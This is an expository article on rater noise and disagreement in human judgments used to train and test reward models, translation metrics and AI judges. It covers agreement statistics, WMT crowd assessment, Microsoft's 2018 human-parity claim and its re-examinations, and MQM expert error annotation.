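# Rater noise and disagreement in the human judgments used to train and validate learned evaluators

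## How human judgments train and test automatic evaluators

People who judge the same text often reach different verdicts, either through rater noise or through disagreement. Noise is error, such as a lapse of attention or a score that the same person would not repeat the next day. Disagreement is a difference of view, since careful readers can want different things from the same answer. Both matter in artificial intelligence because developers now leave much of the judging of text to *learned evaluators*, models trained or prompted to judge outputs as people would. Developers train many of these evaluators on human judgments and use further human judgments to test how good the evaluators are.

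Learned evaluators come in three main kinds. A *reward model* scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual recipe. The training data are *preference pairs*: two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model learns to give each response a number r, so that

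P(response 1 beats response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning comparisons into scores. In this model, a response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen.

A *learned translation metric* predicts the score that a human rater would give a translation. One example is Google's MetricX-25 (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*), which takes the source text, the translation and, where one exists, a human reference translation, and outputs a single number. An *AI judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to do a task such as rating a translation from 0 to 100 or picking the better of two answers.

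Reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same work, but separate research communities have mostly studied them. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, found that citations between the two fields made up fewer than 10% of the total. Gehrmann also tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on a reward model benchmark where the task is to pick the translation that human raters scored higher. On hard English-to-Chinese pairs, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time, against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. On hard Chinese-to-English pairs, it was right 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o.

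### Training data and gold labels

Human judgments are used both to train a learned evaluator and to test it. *Meta-evaluation* means testing an evaluator by comparing its scores with human judgments, and the judgments taken as correct are called *gold labels*.

Juraska and colleagues used human ratings both to train and to test MetricX-25. The ratings came from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which collects human ratings of competing translation systems. They first trained the model on ratings from 2015 to 2023, mostly from non-experts, and then on a mixture of these and scores from professional translators. They left out the 2021 ratings of translations into English because those ratings were of low quality. They held back the 2024 ratings to choose the best version of the model and to report how well it performed. Errors in gold labels can therefore make a published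 score less accurate and also change which version of a model its developers keep.

An AI judge that works from a prompt alone may need no task-specific training labels, but its developers still need gold labels to check whether it can be trusted. The standard test for reward models is accuracy on preference pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a prediction counts as correct if the model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. One of the test sets the paper covers, PPE Preference, has 16,000 pairs that people labelled on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots.

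Some benchmarks reduce their dependence on subjective judgment by checking correctness, as Malik and colleagues did for much of RewardBench 2. For instance, a program tests whether a response obeyed an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u", and the researchers verified every mathematics item by hand. Such checks work only where an answer is right or wrong. For translation quality, tone or helpfulness, human judgment is usually the only reference available, and the organisers of WMT26 (2026) still used human assessments as the "gold standard" for translation evaluators.

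An automatic judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on how the human ratings are combined into a gold label. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, reports a case in which the same outputs from one judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

### What a label looks like

Most human labels are scores, lists of errors or choices. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that illustrates the first two. A machine translates the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!"

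In *direct assessment* (DA), a rater gives the translation a single score from 0 to 100, which is 25 in the example. The record contains only this score, so it doesn't show whether the rater objected to the wrong language, the wrong pronoun or the exclamation mark.

An error annotation keeps that information. In the WMT26 (2026) file format, each error has a start position, an end position, a severity and, optionally, a category. A rater who marked "Spanish" as a major error would leave the record *start 14, end 21, severity major*, because the word begins at character 14, counting from zero, and ends just before character 21. Under *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), trained translators mark errors this way and a formula turns the marks into a score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) developed the version that WMT uses. WMT25 (2025) deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor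 error and 0.1 for minor punctuation. If the rater also marked "I" as a major error, the translation would score −10, and a segment with six major errors would score −30.

In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a hybrid protocol, raters mark the errors and then directly choose a score from 0 to 100. The guidance labels 0 "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect".

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives an example of a pairwise choice between "Paris." (A) and "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." (B). The annotator's preference is recorded as "B > A". Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale whose middle value is a tie, and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work on Claude, that forces raters to favor one answer. Nearly all developers then reduce the rating to chosen and rejected,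 so weak and strong preferences get the same label in training.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on labels is to have two people label the same items and count how often they match. This *agreement rate* is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. For example, two people who choose between A and B by tossing coins will agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa removes the share of agreement that chance would produce:

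κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate to expect if the two raters kept their overall habits but chose without regard to the item. Suppose that two raters agree on 73% of pairs and that each picks A half the time. By chance both would pick A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both would pick B in another 25%, so pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. The raters have covered a little less than half the distance from coin-tossing to perfect agreement.

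When one label is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even though raters seldom disagree. If two raters screen responses for harm and each flags 5% of them, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. If they actually agree on 92% of responses, kappa is only 0.16. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the plain agreement rate beside the chance-corrected figures. Kappa is still needed because the raters in this example agree almost entirely on what is harmless but hardly at all on what is harmful, and the plain rate doesn't reflect that difference.

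On an ordered scale, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, and ordinary kappa treats them alike. Weighted kappa charges each disagreement according to its size:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)² Eᵢⱼ.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that got an i from one rater and a j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. This quadratic form gives a one-step gap a weight of 1 and a four-step gap a weight of 16. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses it to measure agreement between every pair of experts, and then between the median expert rating and the ratings of crowd workers or a language model.

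Real projects rarely have two raters who both label everything. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, missing labels, and categories, ranks or numbers. It compares the disagreement among labels of the same item with the disagreement to expect if the labels were shuffled across items:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means that raters disagree systematically. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds a language model to a pool of human annotators and computes alpha for the mixed group, instead of grading the model against one fixed answer. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) favour weighted measures like alpha for many annotation tasks, but warn that the weights make a given value even harder to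 interpret. For example, an alpha of 0.5 may reflect a different label quality on a five-point scale than on a yes-or-no question.

### Correlation, and the level at which to take it

Automatic evaluators often score on their own scale, so researchers use correlation to compare their scores with human scores. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ignores differences in offset and scale, so an evaluator whose scores are always half the human score minus 20 still has r = 1. A few extreme scores can change r substantially.

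Kendall's tau looks only at order. It takes every pair of outputs and asks whether the evaluator ranks the two as the raters did. With C pairs in the same order and D in the opposite order, and leaving aside ties, which need rules of their own,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Tau is twice the pairwise accuracy, minus one. Five translations make ten pairs, so an evaluator that orders eight of them correctly has a tau of 0.6. An accuracy of 73% gives a tau of 0.46, which matches the kappa above because random guessing scores zero on both measures.

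The correlation between human and evaluator scores also depends on how the scores are grouped. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the data as a grid, in which N systems each produce an output for each of M inputs, and every output has a human score and an evaluator's score. A *system-level* correlation averages each system's scores over all the inputs and then correlates the N pairs of averages. A *segment-level* correlation uses the scores of single outputs, and can be computed over the whole grid at once, or separately for each input or each system and then averaged. The paper combines these four groupings with three correlation coefficients to give twelve measures. On a well-known set of summaries, no two of the measures ranked the automatic metrics in exactly the same way, and the choice of grouping affected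 the rankings more than the choice of coefficient did.

Someone choosing between two translation systems needs accurate averages at system level, while someone training a model on individual scores needs each score to be right at segment level. An evaluator that does well at one level may do worse at the other. In the WMT25 results of Lavie and colleagues, for the language pairs that had reference translations, GPT-4.1 as an AI judge shared first rank at system level but came 18th at segment level. YiSi-1, a 2019 metric that compares a translation with a human reference, came first at segment level and fourth at system level. Averaging can contribute to such gaps because random errors largely cancel over hundreds of segments but remain in individual scores.

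### True scores, error and reliability

Psychologists and test designers have long had a simple model for this kind of error, and Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, bring it to the evaluation of generated text. Each observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E.

The error averages out to zero over many repetitions and is unrelated to the true score. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between items:

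reliability = σ²_T / σ²_X = 1 − σ²_E / σ²_X.

T cannot be observed directly, but two independent ratings of the same items are enough to estimate the ratio. If X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂, with errors of equal variance, the two ratings share only T. Their covariance is therefore σ²_T, and their Pearson correlation is σ²_T / σ²_X, which is the reliability.

In a hypothetical set of translation scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance is 400, of which 240 reflects real differences in quality and 160 is error. Reliability is 240/400, or 0.6, which is also the expected correlation between two raters. The typical error of a single score is √160, or about 13 points. Averaging three independent ratings cuts the error variance to about 53 and raises reliability to 0.82. If the same raters score translations that are nearly all good, so that the true variance drops from 240 to 40,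 the reliability of a single rating falls to 0.2 even though the raters are as careful as before. Reliability depends on both the raters and the material, and it tends to fall as the systems under comparison grow more alike.

With more than two raters, the usual estimate of reliability is the *intraclass correlation*, the variance between items divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* separates the reliability of one rating from that of an average of k ratings, but it is not always clear which of the two a published figure refers to. If one rater always scores 10 points below another, a "consistency" version of the correlation ignores the gap and an "absolute agreement" version counts it as error. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because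 a consistency value above the absolute agreement value shows that raters differ systematically.

No version of the model detects a bias that all raters share. If every rater gives extra credit for length, the ratings agree, and the model counts the extra credit as part of the true score. Xiao and colleagues found signs of a related problem in a dataset where three experts rated summaries separately for coherence and relevance. Different experts' coherence ratings correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, but each expert's own coherence and relevance ratings correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.65 to 0.71. The experts may therefore have been scoring much the same quality under two names. If so, an evaluator trained on those ratings would also confuse the two qualities, and testing it against the same ratings would not reveal the error.

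Another limit of the model is that it gives each item one true score, so a difference between two raters counts as error even when both views are defensible.

An AI judge that samples its answers can also be noisy, scoring the same output differently on a second run. Xiao and colleagues found that metrics based on language models were less repeatable than fixed formulas. A meta-evaluation may therefore compare one noisy measurement with another, which can make its results hard to interpret. In a case Gehrmann reports, human raters judging whether a summary was faithful to its source article agreed with one another 73% of the time. Language models used as judges matched the human labels on 70% to 74% of items, while two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89%. The two models may misjudge faithfulness in the same way, or the labels may contain so many errors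 that no judge could match them much more often. We can't tell which from the agreement figures alone.

Label error thus raises two separate questions. The first is what an evaluator learns when some of its training labels are wrong or contested. The second is how far an evaluator's score against imperfect gold labels can differ from its real quality, and when such scores can rank two evaluators in the wrong order.

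## Crowdsourced scores for machine translation

WMT used direct assessment to gather many of the non-expert ratings on which MetricX-25 was trained. The protocol replaced two earlier ones that had produced low agreement. Its designers argued that, with the right checks, anonymous paid workers could rank translation systems without help from experts.

### From five-point scales to a slider

When WMT began in 2006, raters scored each translation on two five-point scales: *adequacy*, how much of the source's meaning it keeps, and *fluency*, how well it reads in the target language. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* that in 2007 the organisers measured agreement on adequacy and found a kappa of only 0.31 between raters, and 0.54 when the same rater scored a translation twice. Agreement was somewhat higher when raters ordered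 whole sentences from best to worst, at 0.37 between raters and 0.62 for the same rater, and WMT moved to this *relative ranking*. In its later form, a rater ordered five translations of one sentence, with ties allowed, which gave ten pairwise comparisons.

Agreement between raters did not improve, with a yearly kappa between 0.26 and 0.40 from 2011 to 2014. Most raters were researchers with systems in the competition, and they slightly favoured their own systems even though the interface hid which system had produced each translation. A system's ranking also depended on which other translations it happened to be compared with, so it ranked higher when those were poor.

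Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) had already proposed a continuous scale instead, in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Their main argument is that a ranking discards the size of a difference. A rater who barely prefers translation A to B leaves the same record as one who finds B unreadable. Scores keep that information, and their mean gets closer to a system's true average as ratings accumulate. Rankings need far more data as the number of systems grows, because the number of pairs grows faster, and twelve systems already form 66 pairs.

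A continuous scale also changes how to check a rater. Raters can't be expected to give the same translation exactly the same score twice, so exact agreement is the wrong test. Graham and colleagues instead checked whether each rater was consistent with their own earlier scores, which leaves raters free to use the scale in their own way.

To test direct assessment, Graham and colleagues repeated WMT's 2012 evaluation of Spanish–English systems with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. With equal numbers of judgments, 70% of the pairs of Spanish-to-English systems differed significantly under direct assessment, against 20% under relative ranking. For English-to-Spanish systems, the figures were 66% and 16%. The systems ranked in much the same order as before, which suggests that most of the extra differences were real. But the new evaluation also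 changed the raters, the question and the statistical test, so the scale may not explain the whole increase.

WMT tried direct assessment in 2016 and made it the official method in 2017, after its system scores closely matched those of the previous method. According to the WMT slides *Direct Assessment* (2016), there were enough crowd workers for every language pair into English, but from English only into Russian, so researchers had to keep rating the other pairs.

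### From slider to system score

In the original adequacy task, the rater sees a human reference translation in grey and the machine's translation in black. The rater moves an unnumbered slider to show how far they agree that the black text adequately expresses the meaning of the grey text. They see one translation at a time and cannot go back. Raters don't need to know the source language, but a bad reference can lower the score of a good translation.

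From 2018, WMT also tried showing raters the source text instead of a reference translation. This requires bilingual raters, but it lets them score human translations in the same way as machine translations. In an earlier evaluation campaign, raters were stricter when they saw a reference than when they saw the source.

Each task in the design of Graham and colleagues has 100 items:

- 70 machine translations, spread about evenly over the competing systems
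- 10 human references for sentences that also appear in machine translation
- 10 deliberately damaged copies of machine translations
- 10 exact repeats

Some control pairs consist of a translation and a damaged version of it, and others repeat the same translation. At least 40 other items separate the two members of a pair. To damage a translation for the adequacy task, a program deletes a run of words, such as four words from a sentence of 9 to 15. A worker passes only if the gaps between their scores for intact and damaged versions are significantly larger than the gaps between their first and second scores for repeats.

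For Spanish-to-English adequacy, 94 of 319 workers passed, and the researchers kept 19,000 of 54,000 scores. The pay was 90 cents for 100 adequacy judgments, or about $1.27 an hour at the average of 25.5 seconds per judgment among workers who passed. Graham and colleagues report that offering a dollar or more per task attracted more people who clicked through without reading.

The next step is to standardise the scores. Each raw score x from a rater becomes a *z-score*,

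z = (x − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation,

which says how far the score lies above or below that rater's own average. Suppose that three raters score the same three translations:

| Rater | Raw scores | Mean | Standard deviation | z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70, 80, 90 | 80 | 10 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Harsh | 30, 50, 70 | 50 | 20 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Careless | 51, 50, 49 | 50 | 1 | +1, 0, −1 |

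Standardising brings the lenient and harsh raters into complete agreement by removing the differences in their severity and in how much of the scale they use. It also gives more influence to the careless rater, who hardly moved the slider. Their two-point spread would barely affect an average of raw scores, but after standardising it counts as much as the harsh rater's 40-point spread, so filtering has to come first.

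Standardising cannot correct scores for an error that no rater noticed. If the third translation drops the word "not" and the first two raters both miss it, its score from each of them is still +1. The filter offers little protection against this, because four missing words are much easier to notice than a fluent mistranslation.

Finally, the organisers average the z-scores, first over repeated scores of the same segment from the same system, so that no segment counts twice, and then over segments (Knowles, 2021, *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*). They group systems into clusters, drawing a line below a system only if it is significantly better than every system beneath it.

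Graham and colleagues designed this procedure for system averages, where random errors cancel out, and warned that accurate segment scores would need repeated ratings of each segment. Segment-level tests of metrics still used the crowd scores, though WMT kept only pairs of translations with large score gaps.

### The 2018 claim of human parity

Microsoft used direct assessment to support its widely publicized claim that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the human quality scores of machine and human translations of a test set.

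Their evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. Bilingual crowd workers saw the source text, three workers did each task, and planted errors helped identify those who weren't paying attention. In the main results, with at least 1,827 scores per system, the best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation averaged 68.5. The difference was not significant, so the system met the definition.

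But worse raters make parity easier to achieve under Microsoft's definition, because a non-significant result can mean either that two things are equal or that the test was too weak to separate them. Suppose the human translations are 3 points better, single scores have a standard deviation of 25, and each side gets 600 independent scores. The standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/600), or about 1.4 points, and a test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 55% of the time. If half the scores were random, the expected gap would shrink to 1.5 points and the chance of detecting it would fall to about 18%.

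Microsoft's filter makes so many random scores unlikely, but attentive raters who miss subtle errors shrink the measured gap in the same way. To support a claim of equality, researchers would need to state in advance how small a difference counts as negligible, then show that the confidence interval lies within that limit. In the example, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.8 points on either side of the estimate, so an observed difference of zero would not rule out a real gap of 2 points.

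The verdict in Microsoft's evaluation could change with the amount of data. Hassan and colleagues ran the evaluation three times on the same segments, with nearly the same raters. One comparison text was a machine translation that people had corrected. Microsoft's systems were significantly better than this text in the first round but not in the second or third, which counted as parity under the paper's definition. When the researchers pooled the three rounds, the difference was significant again.

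### Professional raters and whole documents

Two groups soon re-examined the claim using the translations Microsoft had released. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that rating sentences in isolation hid the machine's mistakes. They asked professional translators to choose between the human translation and the output of Microsoft's best system, sometimes for single sentences in random order and sometimes for whole news articles. The table leaves out ties.

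| Question | Unit | Human translation preferred | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 86 of 189 (46%) | 0.24 |
| Adequacy | Document | 104 of 178 (58%) | below 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 106 of 172 (62%) | below 0.01 |
| Fluency | Document | 99 of 143 (69%) | below 0.001 |

Even professionals' judgments of single sentences showed no significant difference in adequacy, but with whole documents they preferred the human translation. This difference in significance alone doesn't prove that context mattered, but comparing 46% with 58% directly gives p ≈ 0.01. That calculation assumes the choices were independent, although only a few raters made them.

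A later example shows that raters can miss errors when they lack context. A machine translation system translated the name of a festival as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only the second sentence, without the Chinese source, has little reason to mark the name as wrong.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, compared two professional translators with three bilingual language-technology researchers. All five ranked a human translation, Microsoft's output and Google's output, reading the sentences in order with the neighbouring source sentences on screen. TrueSkill, an algorithm that turns rankings into scores, gave the human translation 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20 based on the professionals' rankings, a significant difference. The researchers' rankings produced scores of 1.32 and 0.94,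 which did not differ significantly. The professionals also agreed with one another more than the researchers did, though still weakly, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13. The groups were so small that the differences between them could partly reflect the individuals.

Toral and colleagues also found that half of the test set's "Chinese" sentences were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and easier for a machine to translate. Their raters significantly preferred the human translation for sentences first written in Chinese, but rated the machine slightly, though not significantly, higher for those first written in English. They then reanalysed Microsoft's crowd scores for the originally Chinese sentences alone and again found a significant advantage for the human translation. So the crowd had detected some difference, but including the easier sentences first written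 in English had helped to hide it.

The two groups collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). A bilingual co-author checked translations of 150 sentences for errors without knowing which translation was which. The human translation had at least one error in 81 sentences and the machine translation in 118. A second professional translation, edited for fluency, had errors in 103. Professional raters also found this second translation less adequate than the first. A claim of "human parity" therefore depends partly on which human translation the machine is compared with.

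The 2020 paper recommends using professional raters, showing them whole documents, rating fluency separately, choosing texts originally written in the source language, and not heavily editing reference translations for fluency. Its evidence comes from only a few raters, one language direction and one kind of text, but results from WMT offer some support. In 2018, an English-to-Czech system outscored the human translation there. In 2019, when WMT used only texts originally written in the source language and showed raters the surrounding document, the human translation was rated significantly better than the same system.

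### A side effect of adding context

The new format weakened an assumption behind z-scores. Subtracting a rater's mean corrects for severity only if raters see material of similar quality. If one rater averages 70 and another 50, the first may be more lenient or may have received better translations. In an example from Knowles, a score of 50 becomes a z-score of +0.39 when the rater's four scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, but −0.39 when they are 25, 50, 75 and 100.

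When WMT drew sentences individually, nearly every task included all the systems. A task made of whole documents often can't fit them all, and in one 2019 language pair, some pairs of systems appeared together in fewer than half of each system's tasks. Knowles removed the scores of human translations from past WMT data, recalculated the results and checked whether the remaining systems kept their order. The order changed in 4 of the 21 rankings made without document context and 18 of the 25 made with it. Many of the changes were swaps between systems that the original results had not separated, but the clusters also changed in 12 of the 25 rankings with context and 1 of the 21 without it.

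These swaps matter for learned evaluators because WMT tested metrics by correlating their system scores with the average z-scores. Even a small shift between two nearly equal systems could therefore change a metric's result. Knowles suggests having every rater score a common set of items first, to measure each rater's severity directly, or at least having raters judge all systems on the same documents.

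### Crowd scoring in 2025

WMT has since moved from a slider score alone to error marking. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters for most language pairs used Error Span Annotation, a hybrid protocol. They saw several segments of a document together, and the source texts were originals rather than translations. The organisers used MQM instead for two pairs.

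A crowd platform still supplied the raters for six language pairs: English into Ukrainian, Russian, Arabic, Serbian, Maasai and Bhojpuri. The organisers describe these workers as a "paid expert crowd" of bilingual native speakers of the target language with strong records on the platform. Professional translators or linguists rated most other pairs, and researchers and students rated some.

Every rater now begins with an interactive tutorial, and each task takes about an hour and mixes the output of several systems. The organisers dropped the old quality-control check because it was expensive and unreliable, and added what they call "control tasks". Selecting raters in advance now partly replaces the filtering that Graham and colleagues used.

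With these methods, the human reference reached the top cluster in only six of 15 language pairs in 2025. In the other nine, raters found significant differences in favour of machines, which is stronger evidence than the lack of a significant difference in 2018. This evidence still depends on the quality of the reference translations and on what the raters could notice.

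## Expert error annotation and what it showed about crowd scores

The studies that re-examined Microsoft's parity claim relied on a few raters and one language direction. In a later and much larger study, *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in more than 34,000 translated segments and compared the results with the scores WMT had collected for the same systems.

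Freitag and colleagues reasoned that anyone who scores a translation is already weighing its errors, usually without writing them down. A rater in a hurry may overlook some errors or weigh them oddly, but researchers can inspect a written list and reweight it for another purpose. Freitag's team therefore called such lists a "platinum standard" for other kinds of human evaluation.

### Marking and weighting errors

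MQM came out of European Union research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. Its developers supplied a catalogue of error types that users can shorten or extend, and suggested weights of 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because whether an error is critical depends on what the text is for.

In their version, a rater reads the source and the translation of a whole document, highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity. The main categories are:

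- accuracy, such as mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated text
- fluency, such as grammar, spelling and punctuation
- terminology that is inconsistent or wrong for the context
- awkward style
- local conventions, such as the format of names, dates and currencies

An error is *major* if it may confuse or mislead the reader, or if it appears in a prominent place. It is *minor* if the reader would notice it but not be misled. Raters use *neutral* to mark a personal preference. They mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there are more. If a segment is too garbled to pick out separate errors, they mark all of it as a *non-translation*.

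A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1, the same weights as at WMT25. Neutral marks add nothing. A non-translation scores 25, the same as five major errors, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. WMT25 writes the points as negative numbers and allows totals below -25.

Much can depend on a single severity. Suppose a German sentence means "The meeting was postponed until Tuesday, because the minister is ill", and a machine translates it as "The session was postponed on Tuesday , because the minister is ill". Two raters find the same three errors:

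| Error | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "on Tuesday" for "until Tuesday" | major, 5 | minor, 1 |
| "session" for "meeting" | minor, 1 | minor, 1 |
| Space before the comma | minor punctuation, 0.1 | minor punctuation, 0.1 |
| **Segment score** | **6.1** | **2.1** |

Rater 1 thinks readers will get the date wrong. Rater 2 sees that the next sentence gives the new date and considers the error harmless. The segment score is the average over three raters, so it will be 4.8 if the third rater agrees with Rater 1 and 3.4 if the third agrees with Rater 2.

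Freitag and colleagues chose the error weights by experiment. They kept the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10. For each combination of weights, they drew 10,000 new test sets by sampling segments with replacement, and counted how often the systems kept exactly their original order. With weights of 5 for major errors, 1 for minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, this happened 39% of the time for English-to-German and 28% for Chinese-to-English. Raising the major weight to 10 and the minor punctuation weight to 0.5 increased the rate to 43% for English-to-German but reduced it to 19% for Chinese-to-English.

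The researchers also favoured the 5, 1 and 0.1 weights because the resulting ranking of systems matched the one from a separate set of professional ratings. The later agreement between the two rankings is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since the researchers had used the professional ratings to help choose the weights.

### Four sets of judgments on the same systems

The texts were 1,418 English segments for translation into German and 2,000 Chinese segments for translation into English, all from WMT's 2020 competition. The researchers chose seven machine systems and three human translations for English-to-German, and eight machine systems and two human translations for Chinese-to-English. They then compared four sets of judgments.

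| Judgments | English-to-German raters | Chinese-to-English raters | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, 0–100 | 115 researchers and translators | 219 crowd workers | 0.47 and 0.86 |
| Crowd, 0–6 | 276 crowd workers | 70 crowd workers | 3 and 1 |
| Professional, 0–6 | 6 translators | 6 translators | 3 |
| MQM | 6 other translators | 6 other translators | 3 |

WMT's figures are below one because its organisers rated only some documents for each system and discarded raters who failed quality control. On the 0–6 scale, 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, 4 means most of the meaning survives, 2 means significant parts are missing, and 0 means the translation is nonsense. The crowd and professional 0–6 ratings cost about the same, and MQM ratings cost three times as much.

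Each professional judged all ten translations of every document they received, and the documents rotated through all 20 possible groups of three raters. A harsh rater therefore lowered every system's score on a document. This avoided the problem Knowles found in WMT's z-scores, where raters had seen different mixtures of systems.

### How the rankings changed

The tables list the translations from best to worst under MQM. The middle columns give ranks, and the last gives the average MQM penalty.

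**English-to-German**

| Translation | WMT | Crowd 0–6 | Professional 0–6 | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2.35 |
| VolcTrans | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |

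**Chinese-to-English**

| Translation | WMT | Crowd 0–6 | Professional 0–6 | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-A | – | 2 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Human-B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5.03 |
| WeChat | 3 | 8 | 4 | 5.13 |
| Tencent | 4 | 6 | 5= | 5.19 |
| OPPO | 7 | 4 | 5= | 5.20 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5.34 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5.41 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5.85 |

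Both groups of professionals put every human translation above every machine translation. Under MQM, the gap was statistically significant in both directions.

Linguists made Human-P by rewriting an existing human translation as freely as they could, with new words and sentence structures. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten, and the crowd workers ranked it below two machine systems. The professionals ranked it third on both scales. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. But WMT's English-to-German raters included researchers and translators, so the preference isn't confined to crowd workers.

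The system scores from WMT and MQM had a low correlation for English-to-German and a negative one for Chinese-to-English. The Chinese-to-English correlation is negative only because of one human translation, Human-B, which WMT's raters put last and the MQM raters put well ahead of all the machines. Pearson's r, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.7 over the nine translations with both scores, but about +0.3 over the eight machine systems alone.

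The raters may not be wholly to blame for that placing. For Chinese-to-English, WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference, without seeing the source text. Human-A has no WMT score, presumably because it was that reference. Human-B may have lost points only because its wording differed from the reference.

### New gold labels, new verdicts on metrics

Freitag and colleagues also repeated WMT's test of automatic metrics, using MQM scores as the gold labels. The metrics' outputs were unchanged, so any change in their results came from the human scores. The table shows correlations averaged over the metrics.

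| Measure | English-to-German, WMT labels | English-to-German, MQM labels | Chinese-to-English, WMT labels | Chinese-to-English, MQM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System level, Pearson | 0.539 | 0.883 | 0.318 | 0.551 |
| System level, Kendall | 0.436 | 0.637 | 0.309 | 0.443 |
| System level, Kendall, with human translations | 0.387 | 0.123 | 0.426 | 0.159 |
| Segment level, Kendall | 0.170 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.298 |

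The metrics scored much better when judged against expert labels. Nearly all of them also matched MQM's ranking of systems more closely than WMT's human scores did. Anyone relying on the WMT scores would have trusted them too much and underrated the metrics.

The comparison put WMT's raters at a disadvantage, because they had supplied less than one rating per segment, while a metric scores every segment of every system. The samples were also small. With only eight machine systems for Chinese-to-English, the average p-value of the Pearson correlations with MQM was 0.21, so many of the individual correlations could be due to chance.

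The segment-level gain is more convincing because the metrics did better against MQM even though its test included harder cases. When testing against WMT's labels, the researchers followed WMT's practice of discarding pairs of translations whose raw scores differed by less than 25 points. They kept close pairs when testing against MQM.

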